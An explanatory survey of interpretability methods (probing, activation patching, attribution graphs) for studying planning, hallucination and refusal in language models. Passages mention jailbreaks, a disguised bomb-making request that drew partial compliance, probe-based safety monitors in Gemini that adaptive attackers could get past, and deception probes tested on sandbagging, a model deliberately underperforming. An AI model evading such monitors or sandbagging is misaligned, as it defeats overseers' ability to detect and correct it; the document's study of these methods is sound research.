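# Probing, activation patching and attribution graphs in the study of planning, hallucination and refusal in language models

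## What do these methods look for inside a language model?

Probing, activation patching and attribution graphs are three methods for studying how a language model computes its output. A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The methods belong to interpretability, the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal activity. Researchers have used them to study planning, in which a model writes toward a word that comes later in the text; hallucination, in which it fluently states something false or baseless; and refusal, in which it declines a request. In each case, different computations can produce the same text, so researchers cannot tell from the text alone how the model produced it.

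### From a prompt to the next word

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) begins with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the AI company Anthropic, completes it with "Austin". Like nearly all current language models, it is a transformer, and the steps from prompt to answer are much the same in any transformer.

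The model processes the prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words, word fragments or special characters, each at its own position. The first step, embedding, replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. At this stage each vector depends only on its own token, so the vector at the final "is" contains no information about "Dallas".

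The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 96). Each layer has an attention part and a part called an MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron. Both parts read the running vector at a position, compute something from it, and add the result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. After $L$ layers, the residual stream at position $t$ is a plain sum:

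$$x_t^{(L)} = e_t + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(a_t^{(\ell)} + m_t^{(\ell)}\right)$$

where $e_t$ is the embedding of the token, and $a_t^{(\ell)}$ and $m_t^{(\ell)}$ are what the attention and MLP parts of layer $\ell$ add at that position. Whatever one layer writes stays available to every later layer, unless some layer cancels it by adding its negative.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes how much to take from each earlier position and, separately, what to copy from there. In the Dallas prompt, the model produces its answer at the last position, which holds "is", and only attention can bring information about Dallas there.

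The MLP works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. At the position of "Dallas", an MLP might add information about Texas to the residual stream.

After the last layer, a step called unembedding converts the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. These scores determine each token's probability of coming next. The model outputs "Austin", appends it to the text, and runs again to produce the next token.

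All three methods work on a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer and token position. For the Dallas prompt, the question is what these activations contain before the model answers "Austin". The model could infer that Dallas is in Texas and then look up the capital of Texas, even though the word "Texas" is not in the prompt. It could also give the same answer because it memorised the ending of a very similar sentence in training.

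### Features and superposition

The obvious way to read activations would be neuron by neuron, and occasionally it works. In large language models, however, a neuron that responds to one recognisable thing seems to be rare, according to Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Most neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. The usual alternative is to look for directions. A concept such as "this text is in French" would correspond to a particular combination of many numbers, and the strength of the concept to how far the activation vector extends along that combination. Researchers call such a direction, or a unit that stands for it, a feature. Elhage and colleagues admit that a satisfactory definition is hard to give, and they offer three working ones. If concepts do combine in this way, an activation vector $h$ is a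 weighted sum of feature directions:

$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_n w_n$$

where $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is active.

In this picture, neurons can become polysemantic in two ways. The first is rotation, which is harmless. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the example of two features that lie exactly along two neurons. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost. The second is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. This causes trouble because a space can have only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so some of the features must overlap, and reading one of them picks up traces of others.

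A small example from Shi and colleagues shows how a network could represent more features than it has dimensions. Three feature directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first is active, with strength $t$, then reading along the three directions gives $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which leaves the correct strength for all three features. But if all three are active with equal strength, the vectors cancel to zero, and this state can't be distinguished from one in which nothing is active. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. It is reasonable to guess that the features of language are sparse, since most texts are not in French and do not mention a dog. When Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on synthetic data, the networks represented only as many features as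 they had dimensions if the features were dense, and more as the features became sparser. They also say it is very unclear how far this result applies to real networks.

If superposition does occur in language models, researchers have to recover the feature directions from the activations. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of another Claude model, treats this as a case of dictionary learning, an older technique for explaining dense vectors as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes them: sparse combinations of unknown vectors. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that researchers train on a model's activations. In the notation of *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), it computes

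$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first step, the encoder, turns the activation vector $h$ into a much longer list $z$ in which nearly every entry is zero. The second step, the decoder, tries to rebuild $h$ from that list. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one learned feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. A researcher then typically looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a name. (A transcoder, which attribution graphs rely on, is a relative of the SAE that imitates what an MLP computes.)

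A feature's label, such as "Texas", is a hypothesis about the model, and the label alone is weak evidence that the model uses the feature for anything. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that the training finds a sparse way of rebuilding the activations, which does not establish a unique set of concepts inside the model. Shi and colleagues cite a more worrying result, that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

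### Three behaviours and their possible causes

**Planning.** Given the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the output, the earlier words of the second line fit the word at its end. The model could have improvised, writing a sensible line and choosing a rhyme only when it reached the last word. Alternatively, it could have selected "rabbit" before starting the line and then chosen words that led up to it.

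Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for the second account. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to produce that word, which they call forward planning. The same representation must also cause the model to write a context in which the word fits, which they call backward planning. For example, the choice of "an" over "a" after "Someone who handles financial records is" depends on "accountant", which has yet to appear. If a model completing "The capital of Texas is Austin" already represents "Austin" when it reaches "Texas", that representation may well cause the later "Austin", but there is no backward planning because the model would have written "is" anyway.

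**Hallucination.** Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, then answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Summarisation researchers would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but researchers who work on factual questions would not. The paper defines an output as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false according to a stated reference and a stated rule for resolving conflicts. A slightly wider working definition, a fluent statement that is false or has no basis, also covers unsupported guesses. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "Pickleball" when asked to complete a sentence about which sport Michael Batkin plays, though it had no basis for the answer.

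A false answer can mean that the model lacks the fact, or has it but fails to use it. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, told these cases apart by the model's behaviour. They had a model answer each question six times and counted the fact as known if all six answers were right, and as missing if none was. Then they changed the wording around the known questions. Mistral-7B, a small open model, correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but answered the Pacific after a preamble asking for factual and precise answers. Across three models and two sets of questions, between 4% and 24% of the answers to known questions were wrong after the wording changed.

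The test is sensible, but it can misclassify cases. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes correct answers that a model never produced in 1,000 attempts, although it could rank them above every incorrect candidate. With only six attempts, the test would presumably have counted those facts as missing. This is one reason to look at the activations. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) ask whether the correct answer can be decoded from the model's intermediate states, separately from whether the model ranks it first at the end.

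**Refusal.** The simplest way to detect a refusal is to search for stock phrases. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) counts a response as a refusal if it contains any of twelve strings, such as "I cannot" or "As an AI", and separately scores whether the response is safe. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead judge whether the response delivers all of the requested content, a recognisable part of it, or none. Lindsey and colleagues report a disguised request for bomb-making instructions to which Claude 3.5 Haiku replied with some ingredients and then "However, I cannot provide detailed instructions". A phrase search would count this as a refusal. Judging the content delivered would count it as partial compliance, and is the better standard where safety is at stake.

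A model can also decline because it does not have the answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) treats this as a distinct type of refusal. It belongs with the topic of hallucination, because a model that does not have the answer should decline instead of guessing. "Refusal" without a qualifier usually means refusal for safety reasons.

When a model complies with a request it should have refused, its output alone does not show why. For example, bleach and ammonia together give off a toxic gas, and Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to write an advertisement for cleaning with both, though it will write one for either. If another model writes the advertisement, it may not have represented the danger at all, or it may have represented the danger with too weak an effect on the output to produce a refusal. The same uncertainty applies to any jailbreak, which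 is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would ordinarily refuse. The right fix depends on the cause, because improving a model's recognition of harm does not help if the model already recognises it.

### Is the information present, does the model use it, and by what path?

Three questions about the activations help researchers choose between such accounts. The first is whether the information is present, which for the Dallas prompt means whether a researcher can read "Texas" from the activations. The second is whether the model uses that information, so that replacing "Texas" with "California" in the activations would change the answer to Sacramento. The third is what path the model takes from "Dallas" to "Austin", and whether that path goes through "Texas" or bypasses it.

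Probing tests whether a property is present in a model's activations by training a small classifier to read it from them. Activation patching tests whether the model uses an activation by replacing it with the one from another run and measuring the change in output. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes attribution graphs as tracing the individual steps of a computation on a given prompt, in a more interpretable replacement for the model.

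A model's activations can contain information that the model does not use. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) makes this distinction central to its account of how interpretability research can go wrong. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that can only output 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, even though the task requires no planning. Similarly, the activations at some layer might predict very accurately whether a model will refuse, even if that layer contributes nothing to the refusal. Joshi and colleagues note that an earlier layer might encode some other concept, such as violent vocabulary, that affects both those activations and the refusal.

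A failed reading does not show that information is absent, either. Shi and colleagues describe a case where two independent, equally common features share a single dimension with opposite signs. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while the best linear decoder never explains more than half of the variance in either. Many probes are linear, so a low score may reflect the limits of the probe. Later layers may also use a feature without recovering its exact value, so a model can in principle depend on a feature that a particular probe reads badly.

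Showing that a model uses a piece of information does not show how that information affects the answer. According to Joshi and colleagues, an intervention that changes refusal shows only that it does so under the conditions tested, and does not prove that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism. In the Dallas prompt, for example, replacing the early activations for "Dallas" with those for "Oakland" should change the answer to Sacramento if the model works out the state first, but also if it has simply memorised a capital for each city. To tell which is happening, a researcher has to trace the influence of "Dallas" through the layers and check whether it passes through a representation of the state.

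## What does a probe show?

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones before it starts to reply. The usual first step is to train a probe on the model's activations. Probes are easy to train and often score above 90%, but interpreting such a score is much harder.

### Training and testing a probe

The researcher collects a thousand or so requests and labels each one 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. The next step is to run the model on every request and record the activation vector at one chosen layer and position, for example the residual stream after layer 15 at the last token. The model itself does not change. Only the probe learns, and in the simplest case it is a logistic regression:

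$$p(\text{harmful} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Here $h$ is the recorded activation vector. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ until the predicted probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. The weights form a direction in activation space, and the probe reads how far $h$ extends along it. If the property has more than two values, as part of speech does, each value $k$ gets its own weights, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

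$$p(y = k \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_k \cdot h + b_k}}{\sum_j e^{w_j \cdot h + b_j}}$$

The researcher must then test the probe on examples left out of the training, because an activation vector can have several thousand entries, and with that many weights a linear probe can fit even arbitrary labels on a thousand training examples. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained their probes for rhyme on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200 others. The score also needs a baseline. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a probe to recognise names of people, places and the like. It scored 93.5%, but always guessing the most common label would have scored 86.1%. If the researcher tries forty layers and picks the best, the final test needs fresh data, since the best of forty scores is partly due to luck.

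A linear probe can only read a property that lies along a direction. An MLP probe adds a small hidden layer and computes $\text{softmax}(W_2\,g(W_1 h))$, where $g$ is the ReLU. It can read a property that is present when exactly one of two features is active, which no single direction captures. However, the hidden layer also lets the probe compute more of the property itself instead of reading it from the model.

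There is also a way to get a direction with no fitting at all. The researcher averages the activations for each label and subtracts:

$$w = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

This is the difference in means. A classifier based on it labels a request harmful if $w \cdot h$ is above a threshold, such as the point halfway between the two averages. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers first used this direction for steering and later as a classifier.

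Difference in means and logistic regression can give different directions on the same data. For example, an activation might have two entries: the property plus some noise, and the same noise alone. Logistic regression can learn to subtract the second entry from the first, which cancels the noise and recovers the property exactly. The difference in means gives the second entry no weight, because that entry's average is the same for both labels. It is the worse classifier here, but it points in the direction the activations move when the property changes, so it is the more natural choice for an intervention.

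### Control tasks and selectivity

A high score may mean only that the probe has learned the task from its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each distinct word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared, so that "dog" might be a verb every time. Such labels have nothing to do with grammar, and a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang named this a control task and defined

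$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They ran the check on ELMo, a language model that predates today's chatbots. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Judged only by accuracy on the real tags, the two probes would have looked equally good. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered its accuracy.

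Suppose that a probe for whether a word names a person scores 92% on the real labels and 88% on random control labels. Its selectivity is 92 − 88 = 4 points. The probe is evidently very good at memorising words, so its 92% is weak evidence that the model represents persons as such. A probe that scored 90% and 60% would be better evidence, despite its lower accuracy. A probe that could have memorised the words may still have read the real property, so more than 4 of the 92 points may come from the model's representation. When selectivity is low, we cannot tell from the score whether the probe read the property or memorised the words.

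*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks on the grounds that the best solver of one is a pure memoriser, which makes the task a poor stand-in for language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74.5% on random tags. This score would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with a measure of how compactly one can encode the labels given the activations, which penalises a probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule.

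Researchers still use this idea, and now design the control to test for the specific shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies probes that predict whether patching in a given state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching in early states succeeds more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a state comes. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The paper scores probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, so position alone cannot explain their success.

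Another useful baseline is a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which a simple probe on such a network's activations predicts better than chance whether a film review is positive. Even a random network mixes its inputs in so many ways that a linear probe can often find a usable combination. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, tested this in a simulation with two hidden coordinates. Once a random network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from it as well as from a trained one. The networks differed only when the coordinates were used to predict the activations. At a width of 1,024, the coordinates explained over 99% of the variation in the activations of a network trained with a penalty on large weights, and roughly 20% in the random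 network. Their other experiments are on vision models, so it is unclear how far this applies to language models, but the random baseline is easy to run and there is no good reason to leave it out.

### Correlated properties

Even a selective probe may detect something that is only correlated with the property. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Qwen3-14B, an open model, to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive problems. The probes reached 100% accuracy, but each kind of problem came from its own dataset, and a probe for the dataset also reached 100%. When they removed everything in the activations that dataset, number of answer options and response length could linearly predict, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the whole separation was due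 to format, which goes a little too far. Because label and dataset coincide exactly, removing one removes the other, so accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model did represent the kind of reasoning. The test does show that one cannot tell from this data whether the probes detected format or the kind of reasoning.

The same problem affects probes for harmful requests. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one harmful and one harmless dataset, and the probes were over 98% accurate on held-out examples from the same sources. On two harmful datasets not used in training, they correctly classified only between 0% and 43% of the requests as harmful. One plausible reason is that the harmful training examples were mostly questions and the harmless ones instructions, while the new harmful examples were also instructions.

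Wang and colleagues then rewrote harmful requests to remove only the harm, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged most of the rewritten requests. When they paraphrased the same harmless content, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%, which suggests that the probes had learned the phrasing. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original data. The models may still have a representation of harm that the probes didn't use because phrasing was an easier cue in the training data.

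A probe may detect a cue that correlates with the property in its dataset, rather than the property itself. The better test uses data from elsewhere, ideally data in which the suspected cue and the property are not correlated, because held-out examples from the same dataset share the cue. Early probes for whether a statement is true, for example, failed on negated statements, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*.

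### Information the model does not use

Even if a probe passes all of these checks and does read the property, the model may not use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained small networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still read tense from these networks with 78% to 83% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. They did about as well on networks trained with mixed tenses.

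Much of that information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the word vectors from scratch, accuracy on tense fell to between 61% and 63%, still above chance. In a separate artificial task, a network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half the strings. The "c" was noise for the task, but nothing in training pushed the network to discard it, and a probe could detect it well above chance.

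These were small networks, but the gap also appears in current language models. Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme at the end of a couplet's first line in several large models, but only one of the models they tested used the information there. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that a concept's category can often be read in Qwen3 14B, but the directions it is read from have only a weak effect on the words the model predicts. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer in 74% of cases where the model had just given a wrong one.

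### Erasing the property

To find out whether a model uses a property, one can erase it and see whether the output changes. Elazar and colleagues did this with BERT, an early transformer that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed its direction from the activations. For a direction $\hat{w}$ of length 1, this means computing

$$h' = h - (\hat{w} \cdot h)\,\hat{w}$$

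Then they trained another probe on what was left, removed its directions too, and continued until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common label. They had BERT predict words from the altered activations and, as a control, from activations with the same number of random directions removed. They named the method amnesic probing.

Erasing coarse part-of-speech information lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94.1% to 61.9%, against 89.7% for the random control, so BERT evidently uses that information. A probe could also easily read whether a word ends a phrase, with 83% accuracy against 59% for guessing, but erasing that information left word-prediction accuracy at 94%. BERT may have already used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had no clear relation to how much erasure affected word prediction, though six is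 a small number for such a comparison.

It is hard to erase one property without damaging others. To erase grammatical relations between words, Elazar and colleagues removed 738 directions from vectors with 768 dimensions. BERT's word-prediction accuracy fell to 7%, but few dimensions remained, and removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12%. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments and found that in two of them the random control did more damage than the targeted erasure. They then tried removing one direction per label, the average for that label minus the average for all the others, which is again a difference in means. After they removed 41 directions, a probe's accuracy on grammatical relations fell almost to chance, while word-prediction accuracy fell only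 to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% after removing random directions. So BERT seems to use grammatical relations at this point, but far less than the original drop suggested.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, used separately trained probes to measure how completely several such methods changed the target property and how well they left another property unchanged. No method did well on both measures at every layer. Erasing a property was much less reliable than switching its value, such as from singular to plural.

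A probe's direction can also mix information that the model uses with information that it does not. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a sparse autoencoder to split the direction of a truth probe into features. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's choice between "True" and "False" was most sensitive. Ablating features on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Ablating features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. When they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, features on both lists still flipped more answers than those that ranked high only for the probe, but the gap was smaller (12% against 8.5%).

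### When a probe fails

A model may be using information even if a probe for it does no better than chance. The probe may miss the information because the probe is linear, or because the information is at another layer or position. So Elazar and colleagues go too far when they write that the model cannot be using the information in this case.

A probe may also fail because it learned the wrong direction. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. It reached an AUROC of only 0.606. A new probe trained on sandbagging examples, using only the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most, reached 0.869. The activations therefore contained more information for distinguishing sandbagging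 from honest effort than the first probe used.

A single failed probe is weak evidence that a model doesn't represent a property. The evidence is stronger if both linear and MLP probes fail at every layer despite ample and varied training data.

### Prediction and monitoring

With good controls, a probe supports the claim that a particular kind of classifier can read a property from a model's activations at a given place, on data like the test data. It also supports comparisons, for example that the property is easier to read in layer 20 than in layer 5. It does not, on its own, support the claim that the model uses the property, or that the model uses the direction the probe found.

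A classifier for catching dangerous requests or hallucinations only needs to predict well, whether or not the model itself uses the information the classifier reads. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, for help with cyberattacks. Because the model computes its activations anyway, running a probe adds almost no computation. Their best probes did about as well as a language model asked to judge each request, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the 8% of requests with the least certain probe results to a language model lowered the error rate further. Google DeepMind has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini.

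A monitor does have to work on requests unlike its training data, so misleading cues still matter. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. A simple linear probe averages its scores over all tokens, so a few harmful lines in a very long document barely change the result. Probes that take the highest score instead did better on long prompts, but reliability across different kinds of requests also required more varied training data. Neither change did much against attackers who kept adapting their prompts to get past the probe.

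## What does activation patching show?

Erasing a property can show whether a model uses it but easily damages other properties. Activation patching makes a more controlled change by replacing an activation with the one the model computed on a similar prompt. If the output changes, something in that activation differs between the two prompts and affects the answer.

### One activation from another run

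Suppose a researcher wants to know where a model uses the identity of the landmark when it completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
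3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation with the saved one from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

The researcher then repeats the third run for every layer, position or attention head of interest. The usual measure is the logit difference (LD), here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome", scaled by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

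$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run, the effect is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75, so the patch has closed three quarters of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. Neighbouring layers often carry much the same information, so patching any one of them may close most of the gap, and the separate effects can add up to far more than 1. An effect of 0.75 therefore does not mean that the activation holds three quarters of the fact. The effect is negative if the patch moves the model further from the clean answer.

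### Sufficiency and necessity

Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run, which tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the clean activation it replaces is necessary to keep the answer.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use two hypothetical circuits to show how noising and denoising can disagree. (A circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour.) In the first circuit, component C gives the right answer only when both A and B have their clean values. Denoising A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted, but noising A alone breaks the answer. In the second circuit, C needs only one of them. Denoising either A or B restores the answer, but noising either one does nothing because the other still works, so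 a researcher who used only noising would conclude that neither matters.

Finding a component that is sufficient to restore an answer also doesn't identify the earlier steps that produced it. In another toy circuit from the same paper, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output in a run on random words brings "Prize" back because that output already reflects both words, so the test misses the head even though its work was essential.

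Much of the research on patching uses a circuit in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019. The prompt opens with Mary and John going to a store, then breaks off just before naming the person to whom John gave a drink. The model supplies "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) traced this behavior to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads, called name movers, copy "Mary" to the output, and others keep the name movers from attending to "John", which appears twice.

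Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, patched this circuit in both directions, using corrupted prompts with three unrelated names. Restoring one name mover head in a corrupted run (denoising) raised the logit difference by 2.58, but corrupting it in a clean run (noising) lowered it by only 0.29. They prove that the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus an interaction term, here −2.28, which reflects how much the head's effect depends on the rest of the model.

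The interaction can change which heads look important. In the larger GPT-2 medium, the head rankings from the two patching directions correlated at only 0.15 on this task. In GPT-2 small, on a grammar task whose prompt pairs differed by a single word, the correlation was 0.996. The choice of direction therefore matters much less when the two prompts are very similar. Otherwise, it is safer to patch in both directions. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends ablation, new families of prompts and control patches of unrelated activations.

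### Choices that change the result

By 2023 researchers were using many versions of activation patching, with little agreement on the details. Zhang and Nanda made the first systematic comparison, and some of the choices they studied change the conclusions considerably.

Activation patching only finds components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre finds components that deal with the landmark, but not those that recognise English, which do the same thing in both runs. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching from an Italian version of the prompt would find them. The results also depend on which tokens are changed. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the name movers in the names task when they changed the second "John", but almost every version of the method found all three when they changed the names in the opening clause.

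Some early work corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to its embeddings, a technique called causal tracing. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, this gave peaks in the middle MLP layers two to five times as high as those from swapping the landmark. The noise probably disrupts the mechanism as well as removing the information. In the names task, the name movers put 58% of their attention on the correct name when the prompt was clean. With noise, they put 26% on that name and 21% on the other. Swapping the names preserved the attention pattern, with the roles reversed. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps wherever possible, and their evidence is convincing.

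The measured effect of a patch depends on the metric. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Probability can also hide components that hurt the right answer. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the original name had an average probability of 0.03, so patching could lower that average by at most 0.03, and a harmful head showed up in the logit difference but not in the probability. However, a corrupted run strongly favours the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model can look like a partial restoration when measured by logit difference. It helps to check the logits of the right and wrong answers separately.

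A patch replaces activations at one layer and usually at one token position. Information about the Eiffel Tower may be at "Tower" in the early layers and reach the last token only later, so a patch at the last token in an early layer may have no effect even though the model uses the information. The measured difference between positions also depends on the metric. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments with swapped landmarks, the total effect at the last token of the landmark's name was 4.3 times that at its middle tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.2 times when they measured logit difference.

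Patching single heads can miss a mechanism that several heads share. In Ma and Rui's rhyme experiments, no head had a measurable effect alone, but five together did. Corrupting more heads can also have a smaller effect. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by 3.68, but when they corrupted only the 26 heads of the circuit, it fell by 4.75. The other heads support the right name when the circuit is intact but push toward the wrong one when it is corrupted.

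A direct way to check for such interactions is to test two components in all four combinations. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, compute

$$T = Y(\text{both}) - Y(A) - Y(B) + Y(\text{neither})$$

where $Y$ is the logit difference after replacing the outputs of the components named, with the other one held at its clean output. If B has the same effect whether or not A has changed, $T$ is zero. For name movers and the heads that feed them, $T$ was typically 2.6% of the name mover's effect, though the largest value within a run was typically 17%. In this circuit, then, the outputs of these heads nearly add up once the researcher fixes both. Ordinary patching of one head at a time could not have established this, because it never runs two of the four combinations.

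Without a matched prompt, a researcher can ablate a component by setting its output to zero (zero ablation), its average over many prompts (mean ablation), or its value on some other prompt (resample ablation). Zero has no special meaning for most activations, so mean ablation is a little more principled, and resample ablation at least inserts a value that the model computed. *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) notes that researchers don't agree on which to use.

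*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) explains why the choice of replacement value matters for a model that judges statements true or false. A neuron might have an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart, so the neutral value is the midpoint, 4. Setting the neuron to zero pushes it well past its value for the false statement, which does more than remove the distinction. For a neuron with activations of 1 and −1, zero would be neutral. Ahmad and colleagues therefore vary the replacement in steps between the two natural values, so they know how much of the signal they have removed.

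### Paths and directions

An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of it, while path patching restricts the effect to a chosen route. To test whether head A influences the answer through head B, a researcher runs the clean prompt with A corrupted and saves B's output. The researcher then runs the clean prompt again, leaving A alone and replacing only B's output with the saved one. Any change in the answer must have passed from A through B. In the toy "Nobel Peace" circuit, this could show whether "Nobel" reaches the neuron through the early head.

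Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, use a difference in means:

$$h' = h + m\,(\mu_2 - \mu_1)$$

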